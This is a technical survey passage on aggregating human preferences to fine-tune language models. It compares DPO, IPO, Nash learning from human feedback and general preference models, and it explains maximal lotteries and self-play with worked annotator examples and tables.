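If DPO and IPO train on the same pairs, with both answers drawn from μ, their ideal policies always agree on which answers to favour most, because both rank answers by their average win rate against μ. This casts doubt on an example from Azar and colleagues, who report that with four answers and a uniform reference policy, DPO picked the first answer and IPO the fourth. The average win rate was 50% for the first answer and 69% for the fourth, so the ideal DPO policy would also have picked the fourth. The difference they observed must have come from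 the sampling or the optimisation, not from the objectives.

### What changes when the opponent is the policy itself

A method stops relying on a fixed score when the policy is compared with an opponent that changes along with it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) introduced a version of IPO that keeps the same loss but draws the pairs of answers from the policy in training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) explains that minimising the loss on such pairs is equivalent to using self-play to find a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing policies can do better by changing alone. So the same loss can be used with or without a fixed score, depending on where the pairs come from.

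*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) made this equilibrium the explicit goal. The policy writes one answer, and an opponent built from earlier or current versions of the policy writes another. A preference model predicts the win rate between the two, and the policy trains on that prediction. The table shows each answer's win rate against four different opponents in the eleven-annotator example. In the last three rows, the opponent gives one answer 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time.

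| Opponent | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| A 90% of the time | 51% | 31% | 53% |
| B 90% of the time | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C 90% of the time | 47% | 69% | 49% |

A policy that starts with equal probabilities will first move towards A. Once it gives A most of the time, C has the highest win rate, and if the policy then moves to C, B has the highest. Each row ranks the answers, but no single ranking holds for all the rows. (Whether the policy settles down or keeps circling depends on the training algorithm.)

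This is training on a reward only in a loose sense that applies to every method. At every step, the policy receives a number and shifts towards answers with higher numbers, and Munos and colleagues say that the preference signal serves as a reward. But given any policy π that can produce the same answers as the reference policy, we can define a reward τ · h(y) for which π is the ideal RLHF policy, so we can't infer from the existence of such a reward how π was trained.

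A more useful test is whether we could write down each answer's score before training. For DPO, we can compute it from the win rates and how the developer sampled the pairs, and for IPO, from the win rates and μ. With a moving opponent, the scores depend on the policy that training is supposed to find. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy for the eleven annotators gives A a probability of 51%, B 21% and C 28%. Running IPO with this policy as μ would return the same policy, but the developer would have to know it in advance.

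Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, and A, B and C each win half the time against it. A reward that is equal for all three answers is also equal for every mixture of them, so it cannot determine the probabilities.

| Method | What the policy maximises, apart from the KL penalty | Score fixed before training? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Fitted Bradley–Terry reward | Yes |
| DPO | The same reward, held inside the policy | Yes |
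| IPO with fixed pairs | Average win rate against μ | Yes |
| Online IPO and NLHF | Win rate against an opponent that changes with the policy | No |

The distinction matters less when annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The answer with the highest reward then beats every other answer, and without a KL penalty all four methods would choose it.

### Preference models do not depend on how often a pair was sampled

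Methods with a moving opponent need win rates for answers that no annotator has seen, because the policy keeps writing new ones. A preference model predicts these win rates. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and picks the preferred one, then training it further on human comparisons. The loss for each recorded comparison is −log P̂(y⁺ ≻ y⁻), where P̂(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) is the predicted win rate of the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻.

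Suppose that a fraction p of annotators prefer y to y′. The average loss on that pair is

−p · log P̂(y ≻ y′) − (1 − p) · log(1 − P̂(y ≻ y′)),

which is smallest when P̂(y ≻ y′) = p. If the pair appears ten times as often in the data, this expression counts ten times as much, but its minimum stays where it is. The ideal preference model therefore predicts the true win rate for every pair, however the developer sampled the pairs. A fitted reward has no such guarantee, because each answer has only one score to cover all of its comparisons, and the more frequent comparisons have more influence on it. Sampling C twice as often moves B ahead of A in the fitted reward, but an ideal preference model would still predict that 8 of 11 annotators prefer A to B.

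This matters when developers repeat the whole process, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time. Munos and colleagues note that a reward model then has to be relearned, while a preference model can be kept and refined. They also acknowledge a limit: with finite data, a preference model will be more accurate on the kinds of answers it has seen often. And if the developer uses the preference model to train against a fixed μ, the choice of μ still affects which answer wins. (How much welfare mismatched sampling can cost is a separate matter.)

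A preference model must also be antisymmetric, meaning that P̂(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P̂(y′ ≻ y). Suppose it adds ten percentage points to whichever answer comes first. An answer then beats an identical copy of itself 60% of the time, and the win rates of two competing policies need not add up to 1. The theory behind NLHF relies on them adding up to 1, which guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every rival. Language models that read two answers in sequence aren't automatically antisymmetric. Developers can shuffle the order during training, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Running the model in both orders and averaging the results is more reliable, but it doubles the computation.

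### A model built to represent cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposed a design in 2024 that is antisymmetric by construction, called the general preference model. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, each answer has two numbers, (u, v), and the log-odds of the first answer against the second are

s(y ≻ y′) = u · v′ − v · u′.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as antisymmetry requires. If v is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes u − u′, which is the Bradley–Terry model with u as the reward. If v can vary, the model can represent cycles, such as the one among the eleven annotators' preferences. Setting A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.98) and C = (−1, −0.18) gives log-odds of 0.98 for A against B, 0.98 for B against C and 0.18 for C against A, which reproduce the win rates of 8/11, 8/11 and 6/11. Larger sets of answers may need longer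 lists, but a long enough list can represent any pattern of win rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The design also needs less computation than a model that reads answers in pairs, for which the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of answers. The general preference model processes each answer once, and combining the lists afterwards adds very little computation.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested the design on four sets of artificially cyclic comparisons. The general preference model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward got between 50% and 63% right. Any single ranking gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest possible score for the reward was 67%, though the paper compares its results to random guessing. The test shows that the general preference model can represent cycles when the data contain them. On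 RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, it scored 82.3% and a Bradley–Terry reward scored 74.9% when both used a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench comparison has one agreed better answer, so the gains may come from the extra numbers the model uses for each answer rather than from its ability to represent cycles.

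Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a scalar reward's prediction error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from forcing the remaining win rates onto a single scale. They prove that as the model's internal description of the answers becomes more detailed, a lower bound on the first part falls, while a lower bound on the second rises because more preference cycles become visible. The same result holds for DPO. A sufficiently flexible preference model using the same description would avoid the second part.

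In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total error was often lowest with moderately detailed descriptions of the answers. This may reflect how they fitted the rewards, because the best possible reward need not use any extra detail and so would never do worse with it. The more robust conclusion is that better descriptions cannot remove the error that a scalar reward makes on cyclic preferences.

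### Restricted models can overrule a unanimous group

Both kinds of model compute their predictions from shared parameters, which can lead them to violate unanimity, the most basic of Arrow's conditions. Ge and colleagues proved that linear rewards (weighted sums of fixed features) can violate it under a broad range of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their example has six answers in three pairs of near-copies. Two groups of annotators disagree about 14 of the 15 possible comparisons, but everyone prefers c′ to its near-copy c. The fitted reward still ranks c higher. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all 15 comparisons, and the weights that best fit the 14 disputed ones put c and c′ in the wrong order.

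*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example with a single annotator. To fill in some numbers, suppose the annotator values an answer at half its first feature plus its second. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the annotator ranks them a, c, b. Suppose also that the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because this widens the gap between a and the other two answers. It then scores c at about −0.01 and b at 0, wrongly ranking b above c. This mistake hardly affects the loss because b and c are so similar. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among several annotators can have the same effect as the limit on the weights, because large score differences increase the loss when annotators are divided.

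A more flexible reward does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. Three annotators are enough in both cases. The counterexamples grow with the model, from 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These are worst cases built for the proof, so they don't show how often unanimity fails with large reward models in practice.

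One remedy, proposed by Ge and colleagues, is to replace the loss with a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, the rule considers the answers that some set of weights could place there and chooses the one with the most majority wins. It excludes rankings that contradict a unanimous preference. The other remedy, from Hollender and Kraiczy, is to change the data and keep the loss. They show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions of the feature space and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Real comparisons are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, but developers could get closer by choosing or reweighting pairs.

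These theorems concern scalar rewards. An ideal preference model is safe, because it would predict a win rate of 100% for any unanimous pair. A restricted one is not safe in general, as we can show by adapting the example with one annotator. Let f and g be an answer's two features, and let the preference model compute the log-odds as

s(y ≻ y′) = w₁(f − f′) + w₂(g − g′) + w₃(f · g′ − g · f′).

The third term lets the model represent cycles. If the squares of the three weights must add up to 1, the best fit again puts nearly all the weight on w₁, and the model predicts that the annotator prefers b to c. The third term cannot correct this, because it is zero whenever either answer is b. A preference model that can represent cycles may therefore still violate unanimity, so a developer would have to check its predictions on pairs where all the annotators agreed.

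## Which policy should be chosen when no answer beats all others?

Whichever single answer a policy gives, a majority of the eleven annotators would prefer a different one. But if the policy chooses among the answers at random, in the right proportions, no other policy beats it on average, even one built with full knowledge of those proportions.

### The maximal lottery

The majority margin of y over y′ is

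M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y).

It is 1 if everyone prefers y, 0 if the annotators split evenly, and −1 if everyone prefers y′. Social choice theorists call a probability distribution over answers a lottery. If a policy draws its answer from a lottery p and a rival draws from a lottery q, the expected margin is

M(p, q) = Σ p(y) · q(y′) · M(y, y′),

summed over all pairs of answers. A lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q.

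We can find such a lottery by treating the choice as a game. One player picks p, the other picks q, and the second pays the first M(p, q). The first player's maximin strategy is the lottery with the best worst case, which achieves

max_p min_q M(p, q).

This lottery always exists and never loses on average. Every lottery has an expected margin of 0 against itself, because M(y, y′) and M(y′, y) cancel. The second player can therefore hold the first to 0 by copying p, so max_p min_q M(p, q) is at most 0. If the second player had to commit first, the first player could copy q, so min_q max_p M(p, q) is at least 0. The two values are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so both are 0. The maximin strategy therefore has a worst-case expected margin of 0, which makes it a maximal lottery.

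For the eleven annotators, A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a lottery assigns to A, B and C. We only need to test the lottery against rivals that always give the same answer, because its result against a mixture is an average of those results. Not losing to A requires c ≥ 5b, not losing to B requires a ≥ c, and not losing to C requires 5b ≥ a. Together these give a ≥ c ≥ 5b ≥ a, so a = c = 5b. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/11, B 1/11 and C 5/11, and it ties with every answer.

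| Rival always gives | Votes gained on average | Votes lost on average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 5/11 (from C) | 5 × 1/11 (from B) | 0 |
| B | 5 × 5/11 (from A) | 5 × 5/11 (from C) | 0 |
| C | 5 × 1/11 (from B) | 1 × 5/11 (from A) | 0 |

The lottery gives C the same probability as A, although C has the lowest Borda score of the three. The Borda score gives C's heavy loss to B the same weight as its narrow win over A. The lottery rarely picks B, so it gives the loss much less weight than the win. A and C need equal probabilities because B loses to A by as much as it beats C. If the policy gave A less often than C, a rival that always gave B would beat it. B's probability is small because it only has to offset C's one-vote lead over A.

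### From voting theory to NLHF

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) trace maximal lotteries to a 1965 publication by Germain Kreweras. Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, so his version would give each of the three answers a probability of 1/3. Peter Fishburn proposed maximal lotteries independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail. He allowed the payoff to be the margin itself, its sign, or any other function of the margin that changes sign when the margin does. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered the idea, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) used it to compare AI agents.

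One rediscovery came from research on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) studied a version where the best option depends on a context, such as a description of a web user. It defined the von Neumann winner as a probability distribution over policies, which map contexts to options. A policy drawn from this distribution beats any given rival policy with probability at least 1/2.

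Nash learning from human feedback has the same goal. Munos and colleagues define the target policy as

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, the win rate between two lotteries is ½ + ½M(p, q), so maximising the worst win rate is the same as maximising the worst expected margin. With many prompts, the rival can choose its best reply to each prompt separately. The policy's worst average is then the average of its worst results on the individual prompts, none of which can exceed 1/2. The average reaches 1/2 only if every prompt reaches it. NLHF therefore yields a maximal lottery for every prompt, as long as each prompt has a positive probability, the policy can set its answers to each prompt independently, and there is no KL penalty.

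Real language models don't fully meet the second condition, because they use the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a policy must answer both briefly or both at length. On the first prompt, 80% of annotators prefer the short answer, and on the second, 60% prefer the long one. Short answers win 60% of the time on average, so the equilibrium policy always gives them and loses to the long answer on the second prompt.

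Munos and colleagues also show with an example how the equilibrium responds to small changes in the population. Each of three groups cares about only one pair of answers and chooses at random, with equal probability, in the other pairs. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 34% each and y₃ with probability 32%, while RLHF without a KL penalty gives only y₁. If the group shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the equilibrium probabilities change to 32%, 32% and 36%, but RLHF switches entirely from y₁ to y₂.

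This smoothness holds only if the change preserves the cycle. If one of the annotators who rank C, A, B moves A to the top, A beats C by 6 votes to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner. A's probability in the maximal lottery then jumps from 45% to 100%.

### What maximal lotteries guarantee

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if there is one, because any lottery that sometimes gives another answer would lose on average to a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner. If no answer beats or ties with all the others, the lottery must put probability on more than one answer. Maximal lotteries also respect unanimity, so if everyone prefers y to z, z gets no probability.

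Adding exact duplicates of an answer does not change the probabilities the lottery gives the other answers. Suppose the policy can phrase C in two ways and every annotator ranks the two versions next to each other. The lottery still gives A 5/11 and B 1/11, and the two versions of C share the remaining 5/11. But with a Borda-based reward, doubling the number of C's in the comparisons moved B into first place. Brandl and colleagues use a stronger condition, composition-consistency, which also requires the versions to divide their share in the proportions the rule would choose if they were the only options. If six of the eleven annotators prefer the first phrasing, it gets the whole 5/11.

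The third guarantee, population-consistency, is that a lottery that is maximal for each of two separate groups is also maximal for the merged group. Suppose a developer hires thirteen more annotators. Six rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, three rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. Their majority margins are again 5, 5 and 1 votes, so their maximal lottery is the same as that of the first eleven. If the developer pools all 24 annotators, the margins become 10, 10 and 2, and the lottery doesn't change. This works in general because the two groups' vote margins add when the groups are merged, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group cannot lose on average in the merged one.

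Rules that do not randomise cannot combine these guarantees. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that such a rule violates population-consistency if it always selects the Condorcet winner. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the conflict already arises with three answers and at most nine voters. They also prove that no rule without randomisation is both population-consistent and immune to exact duplicates.

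A randomised rule can satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that does. Random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and gives that person's favourite answer, satisfies only population-consistency. For the eleven annotators, it would choose A with probability 5/11, and B and C with probability 3/11 each.

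The uniqueness theorem also needs several other assumptions. In the 2026 version, which covers finite groups of voters, copying the whole electorate must not affect the result, and a single voter who prefers x to y must not receive y for certain. A small group may break ties but not overturn the result of an overwhelmingly larger one. If several lotteries are acceptable, mixtures of them must be too, and adding one suitable voter must be able to settle the choice. The set of possible answers must also be infinite. If it is finite with four or more answers, other rules can satisfy both axioms, although the lotteries they return are still approximately maximal. A language model can write only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the theorem singles out maximal lotteries only approximately in that setting.

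### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) extended Arrow's conditions from rankings to preferences over lotteries and found that exactly one rule satisfies unanimity and independence while treating everyone equally. Under this rule, a lottery p is preferred to q if the expected majority margin of p over q is positive, and the most preferred lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

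Both the individuals' and the group's preferences over lotteries must satisfy three assumptions. Continuity means that a small change in a lottery does not reverse a strict preference. Convexity means that anyone who prefers p to q also prefers a mixture of the two to q. The third assumption, a mild symmetry condition, roughly means that p is better than q to the same degree that q is worse than p. The preferences need not be transitive, which makes the positive result possible because the group's preferences over single answers can still form a cycle. Continuity and convexity are enough to ensure that some lottery is at least as good as all the others.

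In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, while D loses heavily to both A and C. The best lottery picks A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. If the delegates withdraw D, these probabilities stay the same.

The independence condition concerns only the group's preference between A and C, so it is weaker than it may sound. The probabilities of A and C in the chosen lottery can still depend on B. If all eleven annotators moved B to the bottom of their rankings and kept A and C in the same order, C would beat both other answers. C's probability would then rise from 5/11 to 1, and A's would fall from 5/11 to 0.

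A more debatable consequence is that the theorem can allow every possible ranking of the answers only if people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better answer. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must then prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to a certain B, even if B is almost as good as A and C is terrible. Economists usually assume that people compare lotteries by expected utility, which takes into account how much better one answer is than another. Under that assumption, the impossibility returns unless each person only sorts the answers into good and bad. In that case, the only rule that works is approval voting, in which people vote for every answer they find acceptable.

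### Testing the idea on a language model

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proposed maximal lotteries as a replacement for RLHF. Their theorem deals with annotators who are indifferent between two answers. If P(y ∼ y′) is the share of such annotators, the policy that solves

max_π min_π′ Σ π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) + ½P(y ∼ y′)] · π′(y′)

is a maximal lottery. The term in square brackets equals ½ + ½M(y, y′), so the optimisation is the same as in the margin game.

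Most datasets record only which answer an annotator picked. If indifferent annotators pick at random, half of them choose each answer, and the recorded shares already include the extra term. For example, if 50% prefer y, 30% prefer y′ and 20% are indifferent, the data will show 60% for y and 40% for y′, which preserves the true margin of 20 percentage points. Ordinary NLHF therefore still finds a maximal lottery. Indifferent annotators may instead tend to pick whichever answer they see first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order.

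They then ran three small experiments with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter open language model from Google. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour from a short list. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a simulated annotator. They trained one copy of the model on a fitted reward and another with a self-play method called SPO, both without a KL penalty.

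| Simulated annotators | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three with cyclic preferences | Green almost always | About 33% each |

The first population has the same structure as Liu and colleagues' five annotators, with blue as the Condorcet winner and red as the Borda winner. Removing green, which neither method chose, reversed RLHF's result but did not change self-play's. In the third experiment, the three colours have equal Borda scores, so RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary.

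These results match the theory, but the experiments were easy for self-play. Maura-Rivero and colleagues took the win rates directly from the dataset instead of training a preference model to predict them. They also filled 10% of each self-play batch with randomly drawn colours, so that every colour kept appearing in training, and they trained the self-play policy for 30 passes, compared with 4 for the RLHF policy. These steps would be harder to apply if the model had to choose among millions of possible texts.

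With so many texts, there may be no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that a policy can still aim for the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries with no single favourite. Aiming for the Smith set is more useful when the set is small. If one long cycle runs through every answer, good or bad, the set excludes nothing.

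### Other payoffs

NLHF uses the win rate as the payoff of the game, but a developer could transform it first. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied games with payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ. The general objective behind IPO uses the same transformation, but in these games the rival adapts. They assumed that no two answers tie exactly and, for the last two rows below, that Ψ is continuous at ½. The conditions below are necessary and sufficient.

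| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t > ½ |
| The policy also mixes answers if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| The policy gives only answers from the Smith set | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

Many functions satisfy all three conditions, including the log-odds and the cube of the majority margin. With the log-odds as the payoff, the eleven annotators' lottery would give A and C 45.7% each and B 8.5%, almost the same as before. Brandl and colleagues show that the cube violates population-consistency, the axiom about merged groups. Smith consistency therefore leaves the developer many payoffs to choose from, and population-consistency rules some of them out.

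Ψ can also represent the errors of a learned preference model. If the model predicts every majority correctly and rates each answer as tied with itself, a Condorcet winner still gets all the probability, however inaccurate the predicted percentages are. Smith consistency also requires the predictions to be antisymmetric, meaning that the predicted percentages for A over B and for B over A add up to 100%.

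Without antisymmetry in the preference model, the maximin policy can end up always giving an answer that loses to all the others, as a numerical version of the proof by Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose that A, B and C form a cycle in which each majority is 70%, and each of them beats D by 51% to 49%. The model predicts 60% instead of 70% and 20% instead of 30%, but is correct about D. Against a rival policy that gives A, B and C equally often, A, B and C each score (50% + 60% + 20%) / 3, or about 43%, while D scores 49%. D also scores at least 49% against every other policy, so the maximin policy always gives D.

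Shi and colleagues also asked whether such a game could make the policy reproduce the population's preferences instead of picking a winner. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a natural target is to give each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y). If 51% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, the policy would then give that answer 51% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model there is a Condorcet winner (apart from ties), so any payoff that satisfies the first condition in the table gives the winner all the probability instead of matching this target.

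Their impossibility theorem covers any payoff that is a smooth function of the ratio of target probabilities when two answers differ, and a constant when an answer is compared with itself. The function and the constant cannot depend on the target or the number of answers. No such payoff makes every possible target the unique equilibrium.

It becomes possible if the payoff can depend on the number of answers, n. For target probabilities π(y), let the payoff of y against a different answer y′ be −π(y′)/π(y), and the payoff of every answer against itself n − 1. If the policy follows the target, its expected payoff against any answer y′ is

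π(y′) · (n − 1) − (n − 1) · π(y′) = 0,

so no rival reply is better than another. But n is the number of texts the model could write, which is enormous and unknown in practice. The theorem covers only games with payoffs of this form. Shi and colleagues point out that a modified version of RLHF can match the target when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### Objections to maximal lotteries

The guarantee about duplicates covers only exact ones. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the lottery however similar they are. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer Y to X, so Y gets all the probability. The model then produces X′, which differs from X by one word, and 50.1% prefer X′ to Y and also to X. X′ becomes the Condorcet winner, and Y's probability falls from 100% to 0. But such a reversal requires a close contest. If there is only one maximal lottery before the near-duplicate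 appears, a sufficiently similar duplicate can shift the total probability of each group of versions only slightly. How similar it must be depends on how narrow the majorities are.

The same example shows that a narrow majority can fully determine the outcome. With two answers, a maximal lottery always picks the one the majority prefers, whether that majority is 51% or 99%. Random dictatorship would give each answer in proportion to its support, but it would not satisfy more people on average. With an 80% majority, majority rule gives 80% of people the answer they prefer, while random dictatorship gives 68% of people theirs on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Brandl and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein from 1977, in which majority rule also did better.

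That reply is less convincing if the same people are in the minority on many prompts. A KL penalty softens the effect, because with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, a 51% majority's answer gets a probability of only 52.5%, and an 80% majority's gets 95%. The penalty doesn't produce proportional results, however, and it pulls the policy towards whatever the reference model already favoured. (Other rules aim directly at protecting minorities.)

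Maximal lotteries also ignore how strongly people feel. In the college admissions example, they would leave out the Pell Grant whenever a majority slightly prefers not to read about it. Borda-based rewards have the same weakness, but Borda scores reflect how an answer compares with many others, which sometimes helps identify a compromise. Which approach produces higher average utility depends on how people's choices relate to their utilities.

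Developers can also lose the mixture after training. Under greedy decoding, a language model always writes the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random, so it gives the same answer every time. For the eleven annotators, A and C have equal probabilities, and a small training error could decide which one appears. Either way, a majority would prefer another answer. Some of the guarantees still hold. Any answer that greedy decoding produces from an exact maximal lottery has a positive probability, so it belongs to the Smith set, and if there is a Condorcet winner, greedy decoding changes nothing. To keep the protection against rival policies when there is a cycle, the developer must sample answers with the learned probabilities.

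With sampling, two people who ask the same contested question may get different answers by chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a US presidential election, but expect less resistance when a group votes repeatedly on minor matters, such as where to have lunch. Over many draws, the results even out. A chatbot also answers similar questions many times, but the results even out across users, and someone who asks only once still gets a single draw.

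They also argue that maximal lotteries use little randomness, since they mix answers only when no single answer is the clear winner. In simulations with up to 30 options, the lotteries gave a positive probability to fewer than four options on average. Mixing becomes more common as the number of options grows, because a Condorcet winner is less likely to exist. In a standard model of political preferences with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50.

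A policy that writes text can sometimes avoid a random draw. If A and C defend opposite positions on a contested question, the policy can write an answer that explains both. If a majority prefers that answer to each of the others, it is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. But this works only if the policy writes such an answer during training and the preference model judges it correctly.

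## How is that policy found by training?

Three inequalities were enough to find the maximal lottery for the eleven annotators. For more answers, we can write the same problem as a linear program, in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the probabilities p(y) and a guaranteed margin v:

maximise v, subject to Σ_y p(y) · M(y, y′) ≥ v for every answer y′,

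where no p(y) is negative and they all add up to 1. A laptop can solve this for hundreds of answers. But a model that picks from 50,000 words at each position can write about 10^470 different texts of 100 words. The program would need one unknown and one inequality for each text, plus the win rate of every pair, and a developer would have to solve it again for every prompt. Training has to make do with the answers that the policy actually samples.

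### How the KL penalty moves the target

Most methods look for the equilibrium of a game in which both policies pay for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues define the payoff as

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Against a fixed opponent, the best reply has the same form as the ideal IPO policy. At the equilibrium, the policy π* is the best reply to itself:

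π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ).

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. To see why there cannot be two, suppose that π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π₁(y) − log π₂(y) = [P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂)] / τ + constant.

Multiplying both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and summing over all answers turns the left side into KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). On the right, the constant drops out and the win rates add up to ½ − 1 + ½ = 0, because each policy ties with itself and the policies' win rates against each other sum to 1. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π₁ and π₂ are the same policy. Without a penalty, the game can have more than one equilibrium. If annotators split evenly on every pair, for example, every policy is an equilibrium.

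The penalty also changes the target policy. The table shows the equilibrium for the eleven annotators with a uniform reference policy. The last column gives the highest win rate that any rival policy can reach against that equilibrium, ignoring the penalty.

| τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 31% | 56.1% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 21% | 28% | 53.5% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 9% | 42% | 50.2% |
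| 0 (maximal lottery) | 45% | 9% | 45% | 50.0% |

A Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability, and its share depends on the reference policy. Suppose there are two answers and 80% of annotators prefer the first. The equilibrium multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.3/τ), which is about 20 for τ = 0.1. With a uniform reference policy, the winner gets 95%, as before, but if the reference policy gives it only 0.1%, it gets 2%. No answer can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because win rates never exceed 1. For τ = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, which is small compared with the range of probabilities a language model assigns to texts.

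### One step of self-play

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy competes with itself. In each round, the policy writes several answers to a prompt. A preference model compares them with other answers from the same policy, which gives an estimate of each answer's win rate against the current policy π_t. The developer then makes answers with high win rates more likely:

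π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Here η is the step size. This rule, called multiplicative weights, is a form of mirror descent because π_{t+1} is the policy π that maximises η · P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t). The KL term keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

For the eleven annotators, suppose the first policy is uniform and η = 10, a large step that makes the pattern easy to see. The win rates against the uniform policy are 0.561 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.439 for C. The factors exp(10 × 0.561), exp(10 × 0.500) and exp(10 × 0.439) are about 272, 148 and 81. Dividing each by their sum gives the next policy, which chooses A 54% of the time, B 30% and C 16%.

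With a language model, nobody can compute that sum, because it runs over every possible text. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, avoid it by comparing two answers, so that the sum cancels as it does in DPO:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_{t+1}(y′)) − log(π_t(y) / π_t(y′)) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

A developer can sample pairs of answers and train the network to satisfy this equation by least squares. If both answers come from π_t, the developer doesn't need to estimate the win rates. An annotator can choose between the two answers, and the developer can call the preferred one y and use η/2 as the target for the left side. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss using these choices differs from the loss using win rates only by a constant. The loss using choices is the IPO loss with the current policy in place of the reference policy.

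### Why plain updates go round in circles

Repeating the update does not lead to the maximal lottery.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 3 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| 9 | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| 14 | 7% | 1% | 93% |
| 18 | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% | 0% |

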